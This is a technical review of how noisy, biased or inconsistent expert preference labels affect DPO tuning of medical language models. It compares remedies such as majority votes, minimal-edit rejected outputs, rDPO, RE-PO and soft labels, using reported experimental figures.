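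Kobayashi and colleagues then simulated such omissions using images whose reports clearly stated that a finding was present or absent. A language model edited a generated report into two versions, one with the finding and one without it. The radiologist's original report determined which version was preferred. In 10%, 20% or 30% of the cases with the finding, the researchers deleted it from the original report, so the version without it became the preferred output. They used these pairs to tune MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and writes text. The table gives the tuned models' sensitivity, which is the share of cases with the finding in which they mentioned it.

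| Omissions among true cases | Enlarged heart, DPO | Enlarged heart, Dr. DPO | Pleural effusion, DPO | Pleural effusion, Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

Before tuning, the model's sensitivity was 0.70 for enlarged hearts and 0.74 for pleural effusions. Omitting 30% of enlarged hearts therefore erased the improvement DPO had achieved with correct labels. Kobayashi and colleagues describe a steady decline for DPO, but the DPO-tuned model's sensitivity for pleural effusions recovered at 30%. Dr. DPO did not protect against the wrong labels, and it did much worse than DPO on effusions at the highest rate.

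Half of the images showed the finding, so omitting 30% of true cases made only about 15% of all labels wrong. These errors can do more harm than the same number of random flips because they all teach the model to leave the finding out. If a faint shadow indicates an enlarged heart with probability $p$, and 30% of true cases go unreported, the preferred output will mention the finding with probability $0.7p$. The tuned model will tend to mention it only if $0.7p$ exceeds one half, so $p$ must be above 71% instead of 50%. The model would still report clear cases but omit a finding that was 60% likely. Random flips in both directions would leave the threshold at 50%. The results for enlarged hearts fit this explanation, because at 30% omissions DPO also produced slightly fewer false alarms.

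In *Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges*, Kalisch, Seibold and colleagues (2026) tuned models that outline organs on scans rather than produce text. The judge that ranked the candidate outlines was a separate outlining model trained on few labelled scans. On heart scans, the weaker of two starting models had an average overlap of 0.573 with the correct outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. With an unreliable judge, DPO raised the overlap to 0.601 at its best point, but the average over the last six passes was only 0.482. With correct rankings, the two figures were 0.728 and 0.731. The best results and late averages come from different sets of scans, but long training alone can't explain the decline, because correct rankings produced none. On chest X-rays, they also found that wrongly ranked pairs gained influence as DPO training continued, which is roughly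 what one would expect from the way DPO weights pairs whose ranking the model contradicts.

Neither experiment measured how clinicians' mistakes in ranking outputs affect the tuned model. Measuring this would require pairs of outputs where the better one is known, so that researchers could tune one model on the clinicians' labels and another on the correct labels.

### What a majority vote can correct

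If errors are random, asking several annotators about each pair removes many of them. Two annotators who agree on 65% of pairs would each be wrong 22.6% of the time, assuming that their errors are independent. A majority of three is wrong if two or all three of them err, which happens with probability

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3 = 3 \times 0.226^2 \times 0.774 + 0.226^3 \approx 0.13.$$

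The vote reduces the error rate from 22.6% to about 13% and raises the fitted score difference from 1.23 to 1.90. A majority vote of five would be wrong 8% of the time.

A vote can't correct an error that all the annotators make. In the next table, each annotator is still wrong on 22.6% of pairs, but they are all wrong on some of the same pairs, and their errors on the remaining pairs are independent.

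| Pairs that mislead everyone | Agreement between two annotators | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 13.0% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 78% | 14.8% | 12.0% |
| 20% | 95% | 20.2% | 20.0% |

The annotators in the last row agree most often, but their majority labels are the least accurate. Adding more annotators like them won't bring the error rate below 20%. The chemists who relied on the same misleading energy estimate had this problem, and radiologists may have it too. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute omissions to the way radiologists work rather than to disagreement about the images. In intensive care, for example, doctors often order an X-ray to check the position of a tube or other device, and the radiologist may then leave out an enlarged heart. A second radiologist answering the same request would probably leave it out too, but one who had to check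 a list of findings would be more likely to report it.

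## What do error-laden rejected outputs teach?

Builders of specialised datasets can avoid many ranking errors by pairing an expert's text with one that is almost certain to be worse. But DPO teaches the model whatever distinguishes the two texts, so what the model learns depends on where the rejected text comes from.

### One discharge summary, four rejected outputs

In this invented example, a patient with pneumonia also takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The physician pauses the warfarin and writes this summary: "You were treated for pneumonia. Take doxycycline for five more days. Do not restart warfarin until your blood test on Friday." It is the preferred output in every row of the table.

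| Source of rejected output | Rejected output | What gives it away without clinical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong item | "You had your right hip replaced. Keep the wound dry and use your walking frame." | The patient's notes never mention a hip |
| Weaker model | "The patient had pneumonia. The patient should take all medication as prescribed." | It is vague and doesn't address the patient as "you" |
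| The model's own failure | "You were admitted because you had pneumonia. Please take doxycycline for 5 more days. You can restart warfarin at home." | It has the model's habits, such as "Please" and "5" |
| Correct text with an error inserted | "You were treated for pneumonia. Take doxycycline for five more days. Restart warfarin today and have your blood test on Friday." | Very little, apart from any habits of the editor |

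Only the last two rows contain the dangerous advice about warfarin. As rejected outputs, Savage and colleagues used random wrong items for exam questions and a weaker model's text for summaries, so neither set of pairs was designed to target the tuned model's own mistakes. Using the model's own failed outputs does target those mistakes, but these outputs also differ from the physician's text in wording.

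In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to insert errors into real discharge instructions. They gave the model a patient's notes and the reference summary, and asked for a list of edits followed by the edited summary. An edit could omit something needed for diagnosis and treatment, or add something from the notes that wasn't needed. For example, GPT-4 might delete a sentence about warfarin and add that the patient had a flu vaccine. They asked for equal numbers of both kinds of edit and allowed at most five extra words. This limit keeps the rejected summary from becoming much longer than the reference, but not from becoming shorter, so length could still distinguish the two.

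Adding or omitting a fact doesn't necessarily produce a false statement. The pairs mainly teach a model which facts to include, although Mishra and colleagues call all of these faults hallucinations. A doctor and two medical students checked the edits to ten summaries and judged that only 54% of GPT-4's edits and 33% of GPT-3.5's were harmful, as intended. They judged 72% of GPT-4's omissions harmful, but only 35% of its additions. The reviewers agreed little on GPT-4's edits (kappa 0.13), so the 54% is uncertain.

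The labels were much better than the edits. The reviewers preferred the edited summary to the reference in only 7% of their judgements, because one harmful omission is enough to make a summary worse. But DPO also trains the model to avoid the harmless edits in the same summary. *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (2023) describes an earlier version of the method, in which about 15% of the edits improved the rejected summary by adding useful content from the reference. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that both summaries have about the same length.

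Tuning on GPT-4's edits still seems to have helped. Medical students compared summaries from the DPO and SFT versions of each model, looking for missing or wrong information. They preferred the DPO summary in 78% of comparisons for GPT-2, a small, old model, and in 60% for Llama 2 7B. They reviewed only 50 summaries, so the Llama 2 figure is weak evidence.

### Gross errors leave subtle ones untaught

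A model can learn to reject the hip summary without learning anything about warfarin. DPO gives this pair almost no weight once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin, even though the model may still tell patients to restart warfarin too early.

Even so, random rejected outputs can improve a model. In *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation*, Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues (2025) paired each chest X-ray's true report with a rejected one, which was the report of another X-ray drawn at random from the same training batch of 64. No one ranked or edited the reports. A radiologist with 15 years of experience then compared one model's reports on 100 X-rays before and after this tuning. The radiologist preferred the tuned model's report in 33 cases and the original's in 7, and called the other 60 ties.

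Automatic scores also mostly improved. Samokhin and colleagues tuned five versions of three models and evaluated them with a composite score designed to match experts' preferences. All five improved on two large collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus. MAIRA-2, the strongest model, rose from 0.909 to 0.932 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.674 to 0.707 on CheXpert Plus. On a third collection, IU X-Ray, whose reports have a different style, three of the five got worse.

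Random reports have the advantage of coming from the same radiologists as the true ones. Over the whole dataset, style and length don't predict the label, so the model has to use the match between image and report. Because the two reports in a pair are independent, the density-ratio result suggests that the model should learn to favour statements that are more common in reports on this kind of image than in reports generally. Distinctive findings should therefore gain much more than stock phrases, which appear everywhere. This fits Samokhin and colleagues' observation that the tuned models wrote more detail and fewer clichés.

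The same tendency could lead a model to report findings that aren't there. Suppose that a faint shadow indicates a certain disease in 10% of cases, and 1% of all reports mention the disease. With a β of 1, an ideal model would multiply the odds of mentioning it by 11, so a model that mentioned the disease for 10% of such shadows before tuning would mention it for 55% afterward. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but one of the paper's examples of improvement is consistent with this tendency. The tuned model describes a large right pleural effusion and then a small to moderate one on the same side, while the radiologist's report mentions no effusion.

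The radiologist judged completeness as well as clinical quality, so extra detail may have won some of the 33 cases. Further SFT on the same true reports might have produced part of the gain, but Samokhin and colleagues didn't compare their method with it.

### Differences in style become shortcuts

When the preferred output is an expert's report and the rejected output is the model's own, the two usually differ in style as well as in content. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with models that read medical images. The reference answers were usually shorter and more structured than the models'. A model tuned with DPO on such pairs copied the references' length and became better at ranking the pairs, but its medical accuracy hardly improved.

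In *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed this shortcut by rewriting the preferred report. GPT-4o expressed the clinical facts from the radiologist's report in the style of the model's faulty report, so that ideally only the facts differed. Tuning with their full method raised the model's F1 for 14 findings on MIMIC-CXR from 0.627 to 0.654. When they used the radiologists' original reports instead, word overlap with the reference reports rose slightly, but F1 reached only about 0.64, a smaller gain in clinical accuracy.

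*UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports* also pairs original reports with the model's own failures, but style was probably a smaller problem there. After SFT with the hospital's templates, the model's reports already scored 88 out of 100 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with the true reports. The software evaluator then picked out reports scoring below 3 out of 5 for accuracy or completeness. This produced 1,804 pairs, with an unusually large share of rare diseases and ambiguous cases, because the model rarely failed on easy ones.

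Preference tuning raised the model's accuracy on 1,311 real examinations from 4.62 to 4.82 out of 5, and its completeness from 4.78 to 4.82, as scored by GPT-4.1. The scores don't show whether the model stopped reporting the gallbladder's size as the size of the gallstones.

Drawing both outputs from the same model also removes most differences in style. *μ²Tokenizer* (2025), a system for CT scans, generated many reports and ranked them with GREEN, an automatic score that penalises clinical discrepancies from the true report. The model can't tell the preferred report from the rejected one by who wrote it, but it can still learn any bias in GREEN's scores that is unrelated to accuracy.

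### Correct statements in a rejected output

DPO gives each output a single reward, which doesn't identify the words that made it worse. In the example, the model's own rejected summary contains a correct instruction about doxycycline, and training makes that sentence less likely along with the bad advice about warfarin. Training also makes the physician's version of the instruction more likely, so the model may still include it. But if the physician's summary had not mentioned doxycycline, training on the pair would teach the model to leave the instruction out.

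Inserting an error into the preferred text avoids much of this problem. A token's contribution to an output's log-probability depends on the text before it. In the last row of the table, the first two sentences are identical in both outputs and follow the same text, so their contributions cancel exactly. The words "your blood test on Friday" also appear in both outputs, but after different words. DPO raises their probability in the preferred output and lowers it in the rejected one, and these effects only partly cancel. An early error affects more correct text in this way than a late one, because more text follows it.

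Mishra and colleagues also tried a method called SALT, which aligns the two summaries word by word. It raises the probability of every word in the preferred summary and lowers the probability of words found only in the rejected one. With GPT-4's edits, the medical students preferred the SALT-tuned Llama 2 to its SFT version in 74% of comparisons, and the DPO-tuned one in 60%. For GPT-2, the figures were 72% for SALT and 78% for DPO.

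With GPT-3.5's edits, SALT won only 56% of comparisons for Llama 2 and 44% for GPT-2. GPT-3.5 often rewrote whole sentences, which makes it hard to match words between the two summaries. SALT seems to require small edits, and even then its advantage over DPO is uncertain.

### When the preferred output becomes less likely

DPO rewards only the gap between the two outputs' likelihoods, so the preferred output can become less likely during training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability moves to other outputs, which may be harmless rewordings of the preferred one or may mean the opposite.

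They showed this with a single prompt and one-word answers. In each run, a model had to say whether it agreed with a statement, and DPO trained it to prefer one word to another. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of that probability went to other spellings of "yes", which did no harm.

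A simplified version of the mathematics explains how "Yes" can gain. A model represents each word by a list of numbers, or vector, and scores the word by how well its vector matches the model's current internal state. DPO moves that state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose that each vector is a single number for agreement, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The direction is then −1 − (−2) = 1, and each word's score changes in proportion to its own number:

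| Word | Its number | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | +1 |
| No (preferred) | −1 | −1 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | −2 |

"No" has risen by 1 relative to "Never", as the label required, but "Yes" has risen by 2 relative to "No". "No" and "Never" both express refusal, so subtracting one from the other cancels the refusal and leaves only the direction in which "Never" is more extreme. By the same logic, training a model to prefer "Pause warfarin" to "Stop warfarin for good" might make "Restart warfarin" more likely, though Razin and colleagues did not test medical text.

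For longer outputs, they derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If $H_w$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the preferred output and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one, then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

A higher CHES score means that the model represents the two outputs in a pair more similarly. Razin and colleagues tuned a model on each of several groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, which differed in their CHES scores. Tuning on the groups with low scores raised the probability of the preferred outputs, while tuning on groups with higher scores lowered it, and the drop grew with the score. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the drop, so tuning on two summaries that differ in a few words doesn't necessarily cause one.

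The effect can weaken the behavior that the training was meant to strengthen. Razin and colleagues tuned two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own answers. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

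Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop. This term directly rewards a high probability for the preferred output. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. If experts ranked the pairs, this filtering throws away 95% of their work.

Likelihood displacement may also have contributed to the loss of correct diagnoses in the infertility study, where the two outputs in some pairs recommended the same treatment.

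### What minimal revisions gain

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, used the same 32,000 general prompts to compare minimal revision with other ways of making preference pairs. For minimal revision, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote the rejected answer, and GPT-4 Turbo produced the preferred one by improving that answer while keeping most of its text.

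They also tested a new loss, APO-zero, which deals with the preferred and rejected outputs separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l).$$

The first term falls only if the preferred output becomes more likely than it was under the reference model, so the model can't reduce it by making both outputs less likely. The table gives the change in percentage points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers.

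| Preferred and rejected outputs | SFT on preferred only | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal revision, and the model's original answer | +0.65, +2.70 | +0.55, +5.05 | +7.65, +5.95 |
| Two of the model's own answers, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo | +0.65, +4.20 | +4.00, +5.20 | +4.65, +5.35 |
| A stronger model's new answer, and the model's own answer | +2.45, +5.05 | −5.00, −3.10 | −1.70, −4.85 |

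The last row is the clearest evidence that a bad contrast between preferred and rejected outputs can make training harmful even when the preferred answers are good. SFT on the stronger model's answers helped, but DPO with the same answers as preferred outputs made the model worse. Minimal revisions also paired a stronger model's text with the model's own, but training on them did not make the model worse.

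The advantage of minimal revisions over simple ranking depended on the loss. With DPO, minimal revisions were no better than ranking two of the model's own answers on either version of the test, and on one version they gained almost nothing. With APO-zero, they gave the best results on both. Each figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints saved during training, which makes all the gains look larger than a developer could expect. The prompt also asked for clarity and engagement, so the revisions did more than correct errors. In the example D'Oosterlinck and colleagues print, GPT-4 Turbo corrects a count of Paris restaurants and adds a remark about the city's reputation for food.

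Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues tested minimal edits in medicine. If a model's answer was wrong, a language model corrected only the clinical error to make the preferred output. If the answer was right, a language model inserted a plausible error to make the rejected output. They tuned a medical model, HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B, on these pairs, which kept the model's own style, and separately on pairs in which both answers had the short format of the references. On SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, DPO gave 64.3% accuracy with the pairs in the model's style and 62.0% with those in the reference style. Their own loss, FIRE-MPO, gave 68.1% and 63.8%.

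### Giving more weight to clinical words

FIRE-MPO counts only the words that differ between the preferred and rejected outputs, and a penalty keeps the model's other words close to the reference model. It also trains on copies of each image in which noise hides the relevant area, with the preference reversed. On chest X-ray reports, HuatuoGPT-Vision scored 71.6 out of 100 on GREEN before tuning, 71.7 after DPO and 80.7 after FIRE-MPO. Without the altered images, FIRE-MPO scored 81.8, so the gain on reports didn't come from those images.

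Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues compared three tuning methods by having a model tuned with each one score the same radiologists' reports. For each report, they recorded which model had raised the probability of the medical words most, relative to the reference model. FIRE-MPO led in 59% of reports, MMedPO in 27% and DPO in 14%. MMedPO gives clinically important pairs more weight but treats each output as a whole. For non-medical words, DPO led most often, in 36% of reports. These figures only compare the methods with each other, so they don't show how much of DPO's effect fell on medical words.

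Concentrating the reward on a few words can destabilise training. Without the penalty that keeps FIRE-MPO close to the reference model, its GREEN score fell from 80.7 to 58.4, far below the score before tuning. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) reports a similar limit when clinical findings are given extra weight without using preference pairs. Raising that weight from 8 to 10 worsened both the wording and the clinical accuracy of the reports.

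Several other methods from 2026 decide in advance which words matter:

- *Weighting What Matters* (2026) gives extra weight during SFT to 56 keywords in eye reports. Of these, 34 describe severity or extent, such as "thick", and 22 describe diagnoses or signs of disease, such as "fluid".
- *HERO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning and gives more weight to words that are distinctive of particular reports, with a further boost for names of diseases. It then rescales the weights so that their average stays at one.
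- *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) finds important words partly by measuring how strongly each one affects an automatic classifier of chest diseases.

Weighting words by fixed lists or by frequency can miss the word that decides the meaning. "Effusion" and "no effusion" differ only in "no", which would get a low weight for distinctiveness because it appears in nearly every radiology report. In the discharge summary, the decisive word is "not". Methods that compare the two outputs, such as FIRE-MPO and SALT, give weight to such words whenever they differ between the outputs.

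### When the preferred output is also wrong

If both outputs contain the same error, training on the pair does little to correct it. An error found only in the preferred output is worse, because training makes it more likely. For example, an expert could reasonably prefer a summary with the right advice about warfarin but the wrong dose of doxycycline over one with the right dose but the wrong advice. DPO would then reinforce the wrong dose, and a method that rewards only the differing words could reinforce it even more strongly.

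Expert reports also contain errors. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that radiologists leave findings out. Some reports also compare the image with an earlier X-ray. If the model sees only the current image, training it to prefer such a report teaches it to invent comparisons.

Language models add errors of their own when they write the preferred output. Hu and colleagues normally gave GPT-4o a list of findings the model had missed, invented or wrongly affirmed or denied. Tuning on the reports GPT-4o rewrote with this list raised F1 from 0.627 to 0.645. Without the list, the rewritten reports were less reliable, and tuning on them lowered F1 to 0.615.

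Mishra and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to improve a small model's summaries, then used the edited versions as preferred outputs. A doctor and medical students chose GPT-4's version over the original in only 27% of their judgements and GPT-3.5's in 33%, so by their judgement most of the labels favoured the worse summary. They found about half of GPT-4's additions useful, but only 12% of its deletions.

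Llama 2 did worse after tuning on these pairs than after SFT alone. Mishra and colleagues suggest that corrections to a small model's summaries were too simple to help Llama 2. But GPT-2 improved, and the medical students preferred its DPO version to its SFT version in 72% of comparisons when GPT-4 had made the edits. The reviewers checked only ten summaries, with a kappa of 0.37 for GPT-4's versions, so the labels may have been better than they seemed.

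A preferred output can also be worse than what the model would write. For such data, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose APO-down, a loss that makes both outputs less likely but lowers the rejected one more. They tested it on UltraFeedback's original pairs, in which models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct had written about 80% of the preferred outputs. APO-down raised the score by 2.70 and 4.80 points on the two versions of the test, while DPO raised it by 1.10 and 4.30. On the minimal revisions, where the preferred outputs were better than the model's own, APO-down lowered the score by 1.05 and 1.20 points.

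## What helps when expert labels are few and inconsistent?

Each remedy for inconsistent labels repairs a particular fault, so a team has to find out why its experts disagree before choosing one.

| Fault | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | A corrected DPO loss | A good estimate of the flip rate, and more pairs |
| Some experts are less reliable than others | Less weight for their labels | Experts with unusual views may lose weight too |
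| Experts hold different opinions | Soft labels that record how the vote split | Several votes per pair |
| Some pairs are doubtful | Removing them or giving them less weight | Fewer pairs and a narrower range of cases |
| The standard is unclear | Adjudication or written criteria | More expert time per pair |

### Correcting for random flips

If experts mislabel a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs purely by chance, a developer can subtract the average effect of their mistakes. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a loss for this in 2024, called robust DPO (rDPO). It combines the DPO loss for the label as given with the loss for the reversed label:

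$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here $L(a, b)$ is the ordinary DPO loss with $a$ as the preferred output. Suppose that A is truly better than B. A share $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels favour A and the rest favour B, so the numerator averages

$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(A,B) - \varepsilon L(B,A)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(B,A) - \varepsilon L(A,B)\big] = (1-2\varepsilon)\,L(A,B).$$

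The terms in $L(B,A)$ cancel. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ leaves $L(A,B)$, the loss that correct labels would have given.

When 10 of 100 labels are wrong, training with ordinary DPO stops once A's implicit reward leads by 2.20. At that point, the corrected loss gives the correct labels a total weight of 20.25 and the wrong ones 10.25. The difference is 10, the same weight that 100 correct labels would have.

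The division also magnifies chance imbalances in the labels, by a factor of 1.25 at a flip rate of 10%, 5 at 40% and 50 at 49%. The number of pairs needed for a given precision grows roughly with the square of this factor, so a 40% flip rate requires about 25 times as many pairs as perfect labels would. At 50%, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

The corrected loss has no minimum either, because the subtracted term grows without limit as the margin on a pair grows. A model can therefore keep lowering its loss by memorising individual labels, including wrong ones. This is a particular risk when each pair has only one label, because there is no second label to contradict a mistake.

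A developer also has to know $\varepsilon$. Agreement between experts gives an estimate, but only if their mistakes are independent. For the chemists who compared molecular poses, the estimate would have been 13%, and the correction would have strengthened labels that were little better than guesses.

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared rDPO with ordinary DPO on general preference data. With Mistral 7B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.1% for rDPO and 28.5% for DPO. With Llama 3 8B, it was 37.3% for rDPO and 40.8% for DPO. These results don't contradict the theory, because nobody knows the true flip rate of these datasets or whether the flips are random. But they suggest that the correction is a poor default for data of unknown quality.

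### Estimating each expert's reliability

Cao and colleagues developed RE-PO to estimate reliability during training. Each annotator has a reliability $\eta$, the estimated share of their labels that are correct, which starts at 0.9. For each pair, the method takes the probability $p$ that the model's implicit rewards give to the labelled winner, and calculates a confidence in the label:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

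The model then trains on $w\,L(y_w,y_l) + (1-w)\,L(y_l,y_w)$. After each batch, $\eta$ moves a tenth of the way towards the average confidence in that annotator's labels. The table gives the weight with which a pair moves the model towards its label.

| Model's probability for the labelled winner | DPO | RE-PO, reliability 0.9 | RE-PO, reliability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
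| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

DPO gives the most weight to labels that the model firmly contradicts, while RE-PO gives them very little. Cao and colleagues write that such labels push the model in the opposite direction. Under their formula, this happens only if the annotator's reliability is below one half. Above one half, $w$ is always larger than $p$, so a suspect label still moves the model weakly towards the ranking the annotator gave.

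RE-PO discounted one label from a text classification task, giving it a confidence of about 4%. Both outputs correctly classified the text as being about a film, but the one labelled as better also contained further, invented questions and answers to them.

The main test with real annotators used MultiPref, whose training data includes labels from 227 identified annotators. Replacing DPO with RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral 7B. The gains were similar when a different language model judged the outputs.

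Much of these gains may come from giving less weight to labels that conflict with the model's predictions, rather than from telling annotators apart. On datasets that didn't identify annotators, Cao and colleagues treated all labels as the work of one person, and RE-PO still raised the win rate by 7.0 points for Mistral and 3.3 for Llama. The improvement also depended on the starting reliability, as Mistral gained 7.0 points when it was set to 0.9 but only 2.4 to 2.9 when it was set to 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

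The method increased training time by about 11% on average across four losses, with no measurable increase for DPO. Estimating each annotator's reliability separately requires a record of who labelled each pair.

### Would a minority school of thought count as unreliable?

RE-PO would probably underrate an expert who is right but often disagrees with the majority, because it measures how well an annotator's labels match what the model has learned, and the model learns mostly from the majority. Cao and colleagues proved that RE-PO's estimates converge to each annotator's true reliability, but only if the model already matches the true preferences and every pair has a right answer.

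Suppose that most psychiatrists on a panel favour warm replies, while one requires a clear statement that the reply comes from an AI. The two standards conflict on 40% of pairs, and the model gives the majority's choice a 90% chance on every pair. RE-PO's estimate of the dissenter's reliability would settle at 62.5%, even if the dissenter applied their own standard perfectly. A careless colleague who disagreed with the majority on a random 40% of pairs would get the same estimate. If the standards conflicted on 60% of pairs, the dissenter's estimated reliability would fall to 37.5%, and training would treat each of the dissenter's labels as evidence for the opposite choice.

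Most MultiPref annotators had estimated reliabilities near 1, but a minority scored much lower. Cao and colleagues call the low scorers noisy because their labels conflicted with the model's preferences. Annotators who consistently applied a different standard would also conflict with the model.

Before reducing the influence of low-scoring experts, a team could show them some of their earlier pairs again. This can help distinguish carelessness from consistent disagreement, because careless experts will often contradict their earlier choices. If the choices are stable, the experts disagree about standards, and weighting would impose the majority's view without any discussion.

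### Recording a split vote

A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. Three physicians labelled each pair for Lyu and colleagues, and the majority vote became the label. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the other 44.8%. The split rate alone doesn't show why they disagreed, since three physicians who each mislabelled a random 18% of pairs would also have split on about 44%.

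A soft label keeps the proportion. If four of five experts prefer output A to output B, the soft label $\hat p$ is 0.8. The simplest way to use it is conservative DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \hat p\,L(A,B) + (1-\hat p)\,L(B,A)$$

Apart from the scale of the loss, this is the same as training on all five votes as separate pairs. The loss is lowest when the implicit rewards give A an 80% chance of winning. If the vote is tied, training pushes the two rewards toward equality, which moves the model back toward whatever preference the reference model had.

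*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different loss, called geometric DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big((2\hat p - 1)(\hat r_A - \hat r_B)\big)$$

The factor $2\hat p - 1$ is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.6 for four votes to one and 0.2 for three to two. It is 0 for a tie, so tied pairs have no effect on the model. The next table shows the share of comparisons that a small Google model, tuned with each method, won against a larger one, PaLM 2-L.

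| Task | DPO with ordinary labels | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning everyday activities | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Summaries of posts | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |

Conservative DPO did worse than ignoring the soft labels on three of the four tasks, although on the planning data it was the best of the three methods at predicting which output had won. The paper attributes this to the difference between fitting the votes accurately and writing good text. A model that reproduces an 80–20 split in the votes can still assign its highest probability to a mediocre output. Conservative DPO may therefore suit a reward model better than a model that writes answers.

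In this experiment, PaLM 2-L rather than people supplied the soft labels, using its own probabilities, and it also judged the results. The gains therefore show what accurate soft labels can do. Votes from three experts give much coarser labels, because the majority's share can only be two-thirds or one.

A test with real votes had mixed results. In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether social-media posts were sexist, using posts each labelled by six crowdworkers. They compared SFT on soft labels with DPO on majority labels, measuring F1 averaged over the two answers. With a small Llama model, SFT scored 0.560 and DPO scored 0.596. With a small Qwen model, SFT scored 0.583 and DPO scored 0.566, a statistical tie. The two methods differ in more than their labels, so this is only indirect evidence about soft labels in preference tuning.

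### Removing doubtful pairs

Dropping pairs on which annotators disagree to raise quality can remove the cases a model most needs. Wang and colleagues made pairs from their posts, using the majority's answer as the preferred output and the opposite answer as the rejected one. They then ranked the 5,536 pairs by a reliability score based mainly on agreement, and tuned two 3-billion-parameter models on different selections of 554 pairs.

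| Training pairs | Llama, F1 | Qwen, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 554 at random from all pairs | 0.543 | 0.533 |
| 554 from the most reliable 30% | 0.510 | 0.521 |
| 554 at random from unanimous pairs | 0.512 | 0.528 |
| The most reliable within each level of agreement, 554 in total | 0.550 | 0.530 |
| All 5,536 pairs | 0.596 | 0.566 |

For Llama, training on the reliable pairs worked significantly worse than training on random ones (p = 0.02). Unanimous posts are mostly clear cases, so a model trained only on them sees few examples near the boundary between the two answers. When Wang and colleagues kept the original mix of unanimous, divided and tied votes, the disadvantage disappeared, but the selected pairs still did no better than random ones. For Qwen, none of these selections differed significantly from a random one.

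Random label errors had little effect on F1. Wang and colleagues replaced the majority label of each randomly selected pair with the vote of one randomly chosen annotator. This flipped 17% of the labels but lowered F1 by only 0.017 for Llama and 0.004 for Qwen. However, training only on tied posts lowered GPT-4o's F1 from 0.724 before tuning to 0.653.

The experiment is a weak guide to training a model to write treatment plans, because its outputs were single words and its annotators weren't specialists in medicine or law. Simply adjusting how readily the untuned models answered "yes" also raised the scores, to 0.604 for Llama and 0.587 for Qwen, which was better than DPO on all the pairs. Some of the differences between selections may therefore come from a change in how readily the models answered "yes".

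Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in much larger datasets. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, they audited five public DPO datasets by having a reward model score both outputs in every pair. In four of the datasets, the reward model scored the labelled winner higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Reward models make mistakes too, so some of the labels it disagreed with must be right. The audit therefore identifies labels that may be wrong but doesn't measure how many are.

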